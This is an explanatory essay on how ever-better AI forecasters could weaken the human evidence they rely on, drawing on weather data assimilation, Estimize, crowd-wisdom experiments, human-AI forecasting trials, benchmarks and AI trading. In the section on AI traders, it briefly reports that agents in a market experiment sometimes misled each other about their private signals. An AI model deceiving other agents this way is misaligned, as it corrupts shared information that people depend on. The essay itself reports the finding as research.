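
Even if every forecaster copied the AI, it would still receive new evidence. A forecast has to start from an estimate of the atmosphere's current state. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) explains that the centre makes this estimate through data assimilation, which combines a short-range forecast with observations from satellites, weather stations, aircraft and other sources.

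Suppose the short-range forecast puts the temperature at an airfield at 12°C, with a typical error of 2 degrees. A thermometer there reads 13°C, with a typical error of 1 degree. If the errors are independent, each source's weight should be inversely proportional to its squared error. The squares are 4 and 1, so the thermometer gets 4/(4 + 1), or 80%, of the weight, and the combined estimate is 12.8°C. Its typical error is about 0.9 degrees, smaller than that of either source.

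If the model improves until its typical error is half a degree, the thermometer's weight falls to 20% and the estimate becomes 12.2°C. The reading still counts, even though the model is now twice as accurate as the thermometer. If ten thermometers with independent errors average 13°C, together they get about 71% of the weight and move the estimate to 12.7°C.

It matters that the computer gets the raw readings. Suppose ten people each read one of the thermometers, combined the reading sensibly with the model's 12°C and reported only their best estimate. Their reports would average 12.2°C. If the computer treated these reports as raw readings, its forecast would be about 12.1°C, although the evidence supports 12.7°C.

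In practice the calculation covers millions of observations. *Behind every forecast* (Snell, 2026) describes how ECMWF monitors them for anomalies, since a faulty instrument could otherwise introduce errors into the model.

AI forecasting still depends on these measurements. ECMWF has built a prototype that skips the usual starting estimate and learns to forecast directly from observations. It uses the latest 30 hours of data from satellites, ground stations, ships, buoys, balloons and aircraft. It can produce a forecast within minutes of new data arriving, and hourly or even half-hourly updates may be possible, which would make more frequent use of local evidence.

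Governments pay for most of the observing network, so weather balloons go up whether or not anyone expects to profit from them. In the port market, by contrast, residents stopped going to the docks once the AI's forecast was close enough to certainty. Extra measurements seem useful even with good models. Cangialosi and colleagues found that official track forecasts were more accurate when US coastal watches and warnings were in force. They believe this is because more data were available then, such as readings from aircraft flown into the storm.

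This protection depends on public budgets. A government impressed by AI forecasts might decide that it needs fewer weather balloons, which could make the forecasts worse.

### Looking for weather stations in politics and business

Governments already collect some information about society in a similar way. They run censuses and employment surveys, and require companies to publish accounts and doctors to report certain diseases. An AI could use all of this information, and people would keep collecting it even if everyone trusted the AI's forecasts completely. But a census takes far longer than a temperature reading, and many important facts never enter any public record.

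In the port example, if the law requires clinics to report outbreaks, information about the nurse's six crane operators could reach the AI within days. The records of the clerk's rebooked containers are in the carriers' own systems, and the carriers may not want competitors to see them. The town could pay for access or require disclosure, though either might meet resistance. The reporter's news about the strike vote comes from one union official, who may have told nobody else.

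People can also have reasons to mislead. A union might want a port's managers to think a strike is close, and a company might hide bad news from its investors. Weather services have to deal with broken instruments, but the atmosphere can't deceive them. They can also check their forecasts within days against the weather at thousands of places, whereas a country may hold a national election only once in several years.

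The closest substitute for a weather station may be someone whose job is to find things out and record them before seeing the AI's forecast. A newspaper can have a salaried reporter keep calling sources even when the AI is nearly certain that a port will close, but it can't make a union official answer or tell the truth.

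## Forecasters who could see the consensus or ask an AI

Estimize, a website where users forecast companies' quarterly earnings per share, has tested what happens when people record a forecast before seeing anyone else's. About a third of its users are financial professionals, and the rest include students and people who work in other industries. Until late 2015, users could view earlier forecasts and their average, called the consensus, before entering their own.

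Da and Huang (2019), in *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, used the site's records to identify which users had looked at the consensus. They examined 38,115 forecasts for 2,147 earnings announcements from March 2012 to March 2015. Users who had spent more than five seconds on the page had errors about 0.7 cents per share smaller than other users' errors for the same announcement. After allowing for differences between users, the gap was about 0.3 cents.

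The averages showed the opposite pattern. Da and Huang split the forecasts for each announcement into those made after looking at the page and those made without looking. The average of the forecasts made without looking was closer to the actual earnings 59% of the time. They estimated that the consensus would miss by 3.8 cents more if everyone looked than if nobody did, which is a large difference given that its median error was 3 cents.

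People who had not looked at the consensus were overconfident. Da and Huang estimate that they gave their own information about 1.7 times the weight that would have made their forecasts most accurate, compared with about 1.2 times for people who had looked. This made their individual forecasts worse but put more private information into the average.

### How the average can get worse when individuals get better

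Suppose a company will report earnings of 100 cents per share. Four people make private estimates and publish forecasts one after another. In one version, they publish their private estimates. In the other, everyone after the first person publishes a number halfway between their own estimate and the average of the forecasts so far.

| | Without looking | After looking |
|---|---|---|
| First person | 90 | 90 |
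| Second person | 98 | 94 |
| Third person | 104 | 98 |
| Fourth person | 108 | 101 |
| Average forecast | 100 | 95.75 |
| Average individual error | 6 | 4.75 |
| Error of the average forecast | 0 | 4.25 |

Seeing the consensus makes the typical forecast better because it pulls the third and fourth people's forecasts closer to 100. But the first person's low estimate now affects all four forecasts. It has a weight of about 55% in the final average, while the last person's estimate has a weight of 12.5%.

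The squared error of an average forecast always equals the average squared error of the individual forecasts minus their diversity, which is their average squared distance from the average forecast. In the example, looking reduces the average individual squared error from 46 to about 35, but it reduces diversity from 46 to about 17. The squared error of the average forecast therefore rises from 0 to about 18.

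### Hiding the consensus at random

The site's records could be misleading if people looked at the consensus mainly when they knew little about a company. Da and Huang therefore ran an experiment with Estimize in 2015. For randomly chosen companies, the site hid other users' forecasts from randomly chosen users until they had entered their own. Everyone could still see the average forecast of Wall Street analysts.

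Da and Huang paired each blind forecast with one made within 24 hours of it by another user who could see everything. They had at least 15 pairs for each of 103 earnings announcements. Individual blind forecasts missed by about 0.2 cents more than the others, but the average of the blind forecasts was closer to the truth in 62 of the 103 cases. If hiding the consensus made no difference, the chance of 62 or more would be about 2%. This is reasonable evidence, but much weaker than it would be if the probability were less than one in 10,000, as Da and Huang report.

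After the blind users entered their forecasts, the site showed them the consensus and let them revise. In a pilot with 13 companies, the average of the blind forecasts was more accurate than the average of the revised ones for ten companies, less accurate for two and equally accurate for one. But for nine of those ten companies the difference was half a cent or less, while for one of the two it was about three cents. Across all 13 companies, both averages missed by about 23 cents. Showing people the consensus after they had entered a forecast therefore did little harm overall.

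Estimize began hiding the consensus from everyone in November 2015. Before the experiment, its consensus had been more accurate than Wall Street's 57% of the time. In the year after the switch, it was more accurate 64% of the time for the same set of companies. The comparison with Wall Street helps rule out more predictable earnings as the explanation, but Estimize may have improved in other ways.

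Da and Huang also studied influential users, whose forecasts other people viewed most. When users could see these forecasts, they gave less weight to their own information, and the final consensus moved towards the influential users' forecasts. Yet the influential users were no more accurate than anyone else. An influential AI that was more accurate than its users would do less damage, since people would usually be moving towards forecasts better than their own.

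### When everyone answers before looking

On Estimize, early forecasts influenced later ones. Groups may cope better if everyone gives an independent answer before seeing the others. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues tested this in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), with 144 students in groups of 12. The students estimated quantities such as the length of the Swiss-Italian border and the number of murders in Switzerland in 2006. They answered each question five times and earned money for being close. Between answers, they saw the group's average, everyone's individual answers, or nothing.

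Students who saw other people's answers became more confident as their estimates grew more similar, but the group's combined estimate did not become significantly more accurate. When Lorenz and colleagues put the 12 estimates in order, the truth also ended up about one position further from the middle. A government that consulted such a group could see close agreement around a wrong number.

*The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (Becker, 2018) reports a larger experiment, conducted with Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola, whose results were more favourable to sharing answers. Its 1,360 participants estimated quantities from pictures, such as the number of sweets in a jar. In one version, each person in a group of 40 had the same number of neighbours and saw those neighbours' average answer before revising their own. After two revisions, the estimates were 43% less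 spread out, individual errors had fallen by 23%, and the error of the group's average had fallen by 10%. Among participants who saw no information about other people's answers, individual errors fell by only 3%, and the groups' averages did not improve.

The groups improved because people who were already close to the truth changed their answers less than everyone else did, so the group's average shifted towards their answers. Becker's simulations suggest that Lorenz and colleagues had too little data to detect such an improvement.

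Becker concluded that organisations might do better to manage how people communicate than to keep them apart. That seems to conflict with Estimize's decision to hide the consensus, but Becker's participants had all answered independently before they saw anyone else's answer, whereas most Estimize users joined after others had already made forecasts. The evidence against showing people a forecast is strongest when they see it before committing to their own.

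### One person at the centre

In another version of Becker's experiment, a randomly chosen person had many more connections than anyone else. Overall, these groups became neither reliably better nor reliably worse. The result depended on where the central person's first estimate lay:

| Central person's estimate | Change in error of the group's average | Change in error of the group's median |
|---|---|---|
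| Pulled the group towards the truth | −43% | −48% |
| Pulled the group away from the truth | +19% | +32% |

The central person could help the group even when their own estimate was less accurate than the group's average. If the true number is 100 and the group's average is 90, a central estimate of 120 pulls the average in the right direction. But if the group's average is 99, a central estimate of 97 pulls it away from the truth, even if 97 is more accurate than almost any individual's estimate. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* likewise argues that the benefit of social influence depends on people's starting estimates.

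The central person resembles an AI that everybody consults, but Becker chose that person at random. People would choose an AI for its accuracy, so it would pull groups towards the truth much more often. The participants also saw only an average of their neighbours' answers and did not know that anyone was central. They would probably have moved further towards an estimate from someone they knew to be an excellent forecaster.

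### Forecasters with an AI assistant

In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), Schoenegger, Park and colleagues tested how an AI assistant affects individual forecasters and the crowd. In November 2023, they asked 991 people to forecast six quantities for the end of the year, including a stock index, the number of migrants reaching Europe by sea, and Bitcoin's hash rate, a measure of the computing power behind the currency.

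Some participants could chat with GPT-4 Turbo, which the team had told to reason like a superforecaster. Others got the same model with instructions to be overconfident and to ignore how often similar things had happened. When asked directly, this deliberately poor assistant was off by 13% to 471%, depending on the question. A control group had a weaker model that was told not to make forecasts.

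People using the good GPT-4 Turbo assistant made errors 24% smaller than the control group's, and people using the poor one made errors 28% smaller. The difference between the two assistants was not statistically significant. The hash rate question largely explains why the poor assistant did so well. Participants may have confused the hash rate with Bitcoin's price, a vastly smaller number, and the poor assistant's higher forecasts happened to steer them away from that mistake.

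The team worried that people would converge on the same AI forecast and make the crowd less useful. They tested whether the median forecast became less accurate, but did not directly compare how much the forecasts varied. The table gives errors relative to the spread of the control group's errors on each question, and lower is better.

| | Good assistant | Poor assistant | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
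| Individual error, all six questions | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.89 |
| Error of the median, all six questions | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| Individual error, without the hash rate | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| Error of the median, without the hash rate | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.15 |

Schoenegger and colleagues concluded that AI help did not consistently damage the crowd's forecast. But without the hash rate question, the poor assistant reduced individual errors by 29% while nearly doubling the error of the median, the same pattern as in Estimize. The result is only a hint, because the team excluded the question after seeing the results, and only five questions remained.

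The good assistant helped individuals on those five questions and, if anything, helped the crowd too. The trial cannot show how people would have done without an AI, because the control group also had one. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that the trial also doesn't show why the assistants helped. People may have benefited from the AI's numbers or just from thinking harder while they discussed the questions.

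### Newer trials with better models

The newer trials are mostly small. For *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, Ming (2026) had people in Berkeley, California, forecast questions from the prediction market Polymarket due to resolve between November 2025 and January 2026. Participants discussed the questions in teams of three but entered their own forecasts. Some teams had help from one of four AI models, and Ming later sorted the members of those teams by how they had used it.

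| Forecaster | Number of people | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 0.147 |
| People who mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 0.104 |
| People who used the AI to check their own guess | 9 | 0.317 |
| People who reasoned back and forth with the AI | 9 | 0.038 |
| The four AI models alone, on average | | 0.055 |
| Polymarket prices | | 0.035 |

Ming's summary says that people who deferred to the AI matched its accuracy, but their errors were nearly twice as large as the AI's. Even the weakest model, which scored 0.071, did better. People who used the AI to check a guess did worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time. Overall, the 42 people with AI scored about 0.136, only slightly better than people without it and much worse than the AI alone.

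The nine people who reasoned with the AI are the encouraging exception. Ming's notes suggest that they looked for things that could make the forecast wrong or that the market might have missed, while the AI handled the data. They scored higher than other AI users on tests of curiosity, intellectual humility and the ability to see other people's points of view. But nine is a small sample, and Ming did not assign people to ways of using the AI, so these nine might have been good forecasters anyway. Some participants may also have looked up the market prices, which were public.

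Ming also gave 30 other people an AI that asked questions and withheld its answers. Of these, 30% reasoned back and forth with it, compared with 21% in the main trial. People who would probably have copied an answer scored 0.149, about the same as people without AI. Nearly everyone disliked this AI, so a company might struggle to sell one like it.

*Evaluating the Participation of Proactive Scouting Agents in Real-time Human Team Meetings* (2026) describes a trial in which AI agents joined teams' discussions of sports forecasts. The agents improved the teams' accuracy, and more than 80% of participants found the agents' contributions useful and timely. But on over/under forecasts, teams did worse than the betting odds implied they should, with or without the agents. The paper suggests this is because agents help people who already understand a question but may do little for people who are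 mostly guessing.

Evidence from businesses is also mixed. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) describes a study of a bakery where AI support made sales forecasts more accurate and reduced waste, but overall sales fell. It also describes a large retail experiment in which the AI did best without human adjustments when conditions were uncertain and forecasts were short-term. Human adjustments helped when conditions were more stable and forecasts were longer-term.

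### Whether a better record earns more trust

Psychologists have long disagreed about whether people trust algorithms too little or too much. In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported "algorithm aversion": people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes often chose a human forecaster instead, even if the human had made bigger mistakes. In 2019, Logg, Minson and Moore reported the opposite tendency, "algorithm appreciation", in which ordinary people gave more weight to the same advice when they thought it came from an algorithm, although experienced forecasters gave it less. The findings are compatible because people in the earlier experiments had watched the algorithm fail.

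Older research on human advisers suggests that people defer more to someone with a better record. Yaniv and Kleinberger found in 2000 that people quickly learned how good an adviser was and relied on the advice accordingly, and that a good reputation was easier to lose than to gain. A dominant AI would rarely give people a reason to lose trust. But people might treat an 80% forecast as a mistake whenever the less likely outcome happened, even though that should happen one time in five.

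In more recent experiments, people deferred heavily but not completely to AI advice. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), people made a forecast, saw advice and then made a final forecast. When the only advice came from a company's AI, they gave it about 65% of the weight in their final forecast (95% confidence interval 42% to 79%). When they also saw advice from a personal AI, they gave 37% to the company's AI and 28% to the personal AI, again keeping about 35% for their initial forecast. By another measure, they moved about as far towards a personal AI's advice as towards a human expert's. In the news experiment that Lu and colleagues reanalysed, by contrast, people who had already recorded an impression gave the AI's prediction only about half as much weight as that impression.

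*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) looked for signs of AI influence on the forecasting site Metaculus. For 179 questions, it compared the crowd's forecasts before ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 with those from February 2023 onwards. After allowing for new evidence, the crowd moved about 2% of the way towards what AI models would forecast. The margin of error ran from 3% away from the models to 7% towards them.

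This is weak evidence that people will resist an AI's influence. Many of the later forecasts may have come only about two months after ChatGPT's launch, and Spiro used newer models' forecasts in place of ChatGPT's. The Metaculus crowd was also much more accurate than those models, with a Brier score of 0.084 versus 0.161 for the best model, so its members had good reason to ignore AI.

None of these experiments used an AI that people believed was nearly always right, and none varied an AI's public record to see how deference changed, so it is unclear whether people would still give their own judgment a third of the weight with such an AI. If they gave the AI all the weight, their forecasts would no longer contain any of their private information. Suppose an AI's forecast is 80 and the average of people's private estimates is 60. If everyone gives the AI 65% of the weight, their final forecasts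 average 73, and an analyst who knows the weight can work back to 60. If everyone gives it 100%, the final forecasts are all 80, and the analyst can't recover the 60.

It is also unclear how people would behave after years of using such an AI. The trials lasted a few sessions at most, so they could measure how people used information they already had, but not whether people would gradually stop looking for more.

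### What it costs to hide the forecast

Estimize's users lost little accuracy when they couldn't see the consensus, because it was only slightly better than their own forecasts. Anyone who had to act without a dominant AI's forecast would lose much more. In Ming's pilot, people without AI had Brier scores nearly three times as high as the AI's.

Much less accuracy is lost if only a few people forecast blind and everyone else can use the AI. Suppose a typical person's error is five times the AI's, which makes their squared error 25 times as large. Spiro cites research estimates of about 0.1 to 0.3 for the correlation between human forecasters' errors. The average of 15 blind forecasts would then have a squared error between four and nine times the AI's, which is too large for the average to be used alone. But if the people's errors are independent of the AI's, an analyst who gave the blind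 average 10% to 20% of the weight, and the AI the rest, would get a squared error about 10% to 20% lower than the AI's. With 100 blind forecasters, the reduction would be only slightly larger, at 12% to 27%.

The 15 could enter their own forecasts, see the AI's immediately afterward, and then revise, as users did in the Estimize experiment. They would get the AI's help before making their own decisions, and the analyst would keep a record of what they thought before seeing its forecast. But they might put less effort into a first forecast that they could immediately change, so the sponsor would have to reward that one too.

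Keeping people blind would also be difficult. Estimize controlled the page that showed its consensus, but anyone can open an AI on their phone. If the sponsor pays for accuracy, people can earn more by secretly copying the AI. One option would be to adapt Estimize's points system, which rewards users for being more accurate than the Wall Street consensus and penalises them for being less accurate. If people were scored against the AI in this way, copying it would earn them nothing. But an honest blind forecaster would usually lose to a dominant AI and might soon stop taking part. The sponsor would do better to follow the principle of a market scoring rule and pay people for how much their blind forecasts improved the combined one.

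## How much independent information the AI forecasters of 2026 hold

By late 2026 the best AI systems were about as accurate as the best human forecasters, but some of their accuracy came from using market prices set by human traders. If people stopped trading because the AI systems were so good, the systems might become less accurate.

### Level with the best people

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several AI systems had probably reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench, which takes half its questions from data series, such as share prices, and half from prediction platforms. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, did not differ significantly in accuracy from the superforecasters' median forecast (one-sided p = 0.41), and neither did systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. On the questions from prediction platforms, Cassi's system ranked slightly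 above the superforecasters, which no AI had done before.

The human forecasts in this comparison come from a single round in July 2024, with 39 superforecasters. The AI systems of 2026 answered different questions, so the institute has to adjust the scores for difficulty, and it acknowledges that the comparison becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although they do better in teams. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is reasonable. The institute planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

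Metaculus avoids this problem by giving people and bots the same questions at about the same time. In its spring 2026 tournament, ten professional forecasters had three days for each question and could discuss it with one another. The bots then had 90 minutes and could not see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus picked a team of the ten best bots based on their results on other questions, so luck on the shared questions could not affect which bots were picked.

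For a yes-or-no question, the bot team's score is 100 × ln(*b*/*p*), where *b* and *p* are the probabilities that the bots and the professionals gave to the actual outcome. A negative score means the professionals did better. The last column of the table shows what each average score would mean on a question where the professionals gave the actual outcome a probability of 80%.

| Tournament | Bot team's average score | Bots' probability when professionals said 80% |
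|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | 71.5% |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | 73.2% |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | 67.0% |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | 65.5% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 79.0% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 79.8% |
| Summer 2026, all 274 bots | −12.08 | 70.9% |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 1 December 2026) reports that the professionals led the bots by 0.26 points, which is far too small a difference to be statistically significant (p = 0.935). That p-value implies a margin of error of roughly six points, so the bots could be somewhat better or worse than the professionals. When Wilson ranked people and bots individually, people took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in spring.

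Both tests therefore suggest that the best AI systems forecast about as well as the best people. Neither shows an AI so far ahead that people would have good reason to ignore their own information.

### Trading profits and two opposing predictions

Some AI developers say they have already beaten the markets. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that one startup founder claimed to have turned $35 into $2 million in seven months by letting an AI trade on Kalshi, a US prediction market, and that another claimed to be beating the stock market by 25%.

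If the Kalshi story is accurate, luck is an unlikely explanation, and the AI was probably using information that the prices did not yet reflect. But it may not have been a better forecaster than the best people. An AI can check hundreds of small markets a week, while a person might spend hours finding one mispriced contract on which they can bet only a few thousand dollars. The founder said that the AI had taken most of the easy money and that rivals with similar systems were competing for the rest. Founders whose AIs lost money have less reason to mention it, so these stories are a poor guide to how AI traders do on average.

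Astral Codex Ten predicts that AI will soon pass the best human forecasters. Bots had been improving by about 0.9 points a month on a Metaculus scale, and the best seemed to be about five points behind the top professionals in July. At that rate, they would catch up in about six months and be well ahead by the summer of 2027.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, by contrast, expect that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially people working in teams with simple automated tools. In a passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes, they argue that forecasts of such events involve a large amount of unavoidable error, and that people are already close to the limit of accuracy.

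The results so far fit both predictions. The bots have caught up quickly, as the trend suggested, but the change between spring and summer 2026 was too small to show whether they are still gaining. According to Astral Codex Ten, another year or two should settle the question.

The limit on a forecaster's accuracy also depends on its evidence. Public data may leave it very uncertain whether the dockers will strike, but the union official who put off the vote has a much better idea. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, an AI could reach the limit for public information and the residents could still improve its forecast. If they are wrong, a better AI would get more out of public information but would still lack what the official knows.

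### How much of the accuracy comes from human prices

On ForecastBench's questions from prediction platforms, forecasters can see the market price from ten days before their forecasts are due. The forecasts of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices, which shows that it mostly copied them. Good Judgment complained that the July announcement did not mention this or examine whether the newer systems were also relying on market prices.

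In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (August 2026) compared the accuracy of 527 sets of forecasts, nearly all from AI systems, with that of the market price. Of these, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market, and none was significantly more accurate after correcting for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. Each beat the market when tested alone (p = 0.004 and p = 0.017), which is a fair test because other people had singled both out before the analysis.

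The result is less damning than it sounds. Dominus says the test compares forecasters with the price they were shown, but it uses the price on the day the forecasts were due. That price was ten days newer and more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.077 compared with 0.084, so a forecaster who copied the displayed price would tend to do worse than the market. Of the 273 entries on the public leaderboard, 69 scored better than they would have by copying the displayed price, although some may have been lucky.

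To test more directly how much the price helps, ForecastBench gave its own AI models the same questions with and without it. ForecastBench converts Brier scores to an index on which a perfect forecaster scores 100 and someone who always answers 50% scores 50.

| Forecaster | Index on questions from prediction platforms |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's models, without the price | 51.5 |
| ForecastBench's models, with the price | 68.1 |
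| Copying the displayed price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

These models did barely better than saying 50% every time when they weren't given the market price, and when they were, they would have done better to copy it exactly. They are a poor guide to the best systems, though, because they lack many of the research tools that systems such as Cassi's use. The superforecasters also saw the market prices and used them. One wrote that a price of 36% seemed about right. Starting from the price is sensible for both people and AI systems, but it makes their scores hard to interpret, because a score of 75 can represent a small improvement on an already good price.

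Close agreement with a market price does not prove copying. One anonymous system among the leading entries made forecasts within half a percentage point of the market price 67% of the time. But about half of these questions had prices within five points of 0% or 100%, where any competent forecaster would often be close to the market price.

In another test, described by Good Judgment, the *Financial Times* compared an AI system with market prices and superforecasters on the Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions since November 2024. The AI was about as accurate as the market, apparently because it relied on market prices. Before the April 2026 meeting, the system wrote that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". Before the September 2025 meeting, it listed Polymarket and a tool based on interest rate futures as its starting points. The newspaper concluded that the AI could not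 yet identify where the market was wrong.

Good Judgment says that superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on the Fed's rate decisions. Its main example is the September 2025 rate cut, which superforecasters gave a 100% chance while the market was in the low 90s and the AI was below 90% for a time. But a 92% forecast of that cut has a Brier score only 0.006 worse than a 100% forecast, and a 100% forecast that turns out wrong gets the worst possible score. The Fed has eight scheduled meetings a year, so the test covered only about 14 decisions. The test is better evidence of how the AI reached its forecasts than of how its judgment compares with people's.

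### When the price depends on the AI

An AI that relies on a market price has a problem if the traders begin to rely on the AI. Suppose the residents' trades, based only on what they have seen, have moved the port contract from 50% to 80%, which is +2 on the log-odds scale. The AI finds separate evidence worth +1, combines the two and publishes 89%. Its forecasts earn an excellent reputation.

The next time a closure is possible, the residents know just as much but wait for the AI's forecast instead of trading. The price stays at 50% and adds nothing to the AI's own evidence, so the AI publishes 67%, even though the evidence in the town still supports 89%. The AI's record would not show this, because it comes from a period when people were still trading.

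The AI could also count its own evidence twice. Suppose traders move the price to the AI's 89%, and the AI then treats that price as new information from people. Adding its own +1 again gives 94%. If traders follow once more, the next forecast is 97%, although nobody has learned anything since the first forecast. A careful developer could try to remove the AI's influence from the price, but that would be much harder with several competing AIs, each reading a price that the others had helped to set.

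How soon people stop contributing will vary between markets. They may keep trading longer in interest rate futures, which banks use to protect themselves against rate changes, than in a small market about one port. The founder's story suggests that AI traders have already taken much of the profit from small markets on Kalshi, but it does not show whether the people who used to earn it have stopped looking for information.

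### What AI systems can do without a price

Some of the AI systems' accuracy comes from sources other than prediction markets. ForecastBench generates its other questions from data series on subjects such as economics and armed conflict, so the systems have no market price to copy. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that AI systems matched superforecasters on these questions in May 2026. By July, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard.

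These questions suit an AI, because a good forecaster can look up how often a share price has risen by a given amount over a given period and adjust for recent events. The institute regards questions from prediction platforms as a better test of human-like skill, because they often require judgment about unusual events. Good Judgment puts less weight on that distinction, since some platform questions also concern things that people can look up, such as whether Messi will score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup.

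Metaculus's tournaments provide broader evidence, with questions on subjects from elections to petrol prices. The bots could not see the professionals' forecasts, so they could not copy them directly. But they could search the web, and may have found market prices or expert forecasts for similar questions.

AI systems can also find facts that few human forecasters would have time to look for. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, describes how an AI agent built by the forecasting company Preseen read Ethiopian election results in the electoral board's Amharic documents. For a question about the Pope's travel plans, the agent monitored Vatican newsletters. De Neufville, a skilled forecaster who works with Preseen, estimates that an AI can do in half an hour what would take a person a week.

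This kind of research is becoming cheap. Astral Codex Ten paid $8 for a forecast of whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. The forecast took five minutes and cited 212 sources. On many questions, nobody would have paid a person to read that much, so an AI could add information that market prices did not reflect.

But somebody had already written down everything these systems found, whereas nobody may have written down what the nurse saw at the clinic.

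### Whether AI traders could replace human ones

If people stop trading, AI agents might keep the markets going, but only if they can infer from price movements what others know. Galanis tested this ability in markets with three AI traders.

The traders' private signals together always determined whether the contract would pay out. The first wave, in January 2026, had 1,772 markets with eight AI models, and the rules varied in difficulty. Galanis reports that the median probability given to the correct outcome was 0.91. It was almost 1 in the two easier versions, 0.73 in a harder one and 0.5, no better than chance, in the hardest.

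In the hardest version, traders had to learn from a price that did not move. The contract paid out only if exactly two of three signals were yes. All three were yes, so it was worthless. Each trader could see only two of the signals.

The first trader saw that B and C were yes. The contract would pay out only if A was no, so the right price was 0.5. If B and C had both been no, this trader would have known that the contract was worthless and moved the price to 0. The others could therefore conclude that at least one of B and C was yes.

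The second trader saw that A and C were yes and also left the price at 0.5. If C had been no, the second trader would have worked out that B was yes, known whether the contract paid, and moved the price to 0 or 1. Because the price stayed at 0.5, the third trader could conclude that C was yes. The third trader could already see that A and B were yes, and so should have moved the price to 0.

This is a version of a well-known logic puzzle. The AI models could describe it when Galanis asked about it separately, but judging by their explanations, none recognised it in the market. People also find such reasoning hard. Galanis cites experiments in which most people managed no more than two steps of reasoning about what others think, so an AI trader that fails here may do no worse than a human trader would.

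In April 2026, Galanis ran another 576 markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The newer models pooled information more often in the three easier versions, but not in the hardest. They made fewer confident mistakes in the hardest version and more often left the price near 0.5. This helps anyone who relies on the price, because a price near 0.5 indicates doubt. Models released since then may do better.

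Letting the agents post public comments made no significant difference in the first wave. In 99% of the markets, their public comments were shorter on average than their private explanations. The agents also sometimes misled each other about their signals. Longer trading did not help either. A town could not assume that AI traders would share what they knew just because they had a place to do it.

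The experiment also leaves out the port's problem, because Galanis gave the agents their private signals. Real AI traders would have to get such signals from someone. In May 2026 the US broker Robinhood announced that customers could connect their own AI agents to their accounts. A clerk could tell such an agent about the rebooked containers and let it trade. This would save the clerk time and might bring more private information into markets, but the clerk would still have to think the containers worth mentioning.

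Losing even a few such people could matter. Galanis cites a study by Bossaerts and colleagues of real prediction markets that used the same scoring rule. Informed traders were a small minority of participants, and forecasts were more accurate in markets that included them. Replacing all the other traders with AI agents might do little harm if the informed traders stayed.

### How many forecasters ten copies are worth

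Astral Codex Ten also asked a second AI system the question about colds. The two systems gave similar answers, 7% and 8.8%. Their agreement is less reassuring if they tend to make the same mistakes. If both had misread the same article, for example, it would be very little evidence that their answers were accurate.

The effective number of forecasters measures this. Suppose *N* forecasters are equally accurate, and the correlation between any two forecasters' errors is ρ. Averaging *N* independent forecasts divides the variance of the error by *N*. With correlated errors, the variance is instead multiplied by (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)/*N*. The group is therefore worth

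*N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. As the group grows, this number approaches 1/ρ. If ρ is 0.5, even a million forecasters are worth no more than two independent ones.

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) measured the correlation for several AI models. In its main test, ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, traded on quiz questions with one right and one wrong answer. The table compares the paper's results with the range of 0.1 to 0.3 that Spiro cites for human forecasters.

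| Ten forecasters | Correlation of errors | Worth | Limit for a very large group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of one AI model | 0.70 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| AI models from different families | 0.40 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| People, high estimate | 0.30 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| People, low estimate | 0.10 | 5.3 | 10 |

The market of ten copies was right 67.6% of the time, no better than the 70.2% for one copy alone. Going from five copies to 40 did not help. At the low estimate, ten people would be worth nearly four times as much as ten copies of the model.

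Begin and colleagues traced much of the correlation to preference optimization, a stage of training that teaches a model to give the kinds of answers people prefer. In a larger, 70-billion-parameter model, this stage raised accuracy from 68% to 78%, but it also raised the correlation between copies' errors from 0.47 to 0.75. As a result, ten copies were worth only 1.3 independent forecasters, down from 1.9.

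These figures do not apply directly to the best forecasting systems. The models were small by 2026 standards, and the quiz covered common misconceptions, not future events. Those misconceptions probably led the models into the same errors. The copies also had no private information, and copies that had read different evidence would probably make more varied mistakes. But Begin and colleagues cite a survey by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 language models, which found that errors were more correlated among more capable models, so better models may not solve this problem.

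Some methods reduce the correlation a little. Giving ten copies different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, lowered it from 0.60 to 0.44 without any measurable loss of accuracy. Mixing models from different developers helped slightly more. Bot makers already mix models. The highest-placed open-source bot in Metaculus's spring tournament included xAI's Grok because Grok's forecasts were less correlated with those of the other models.

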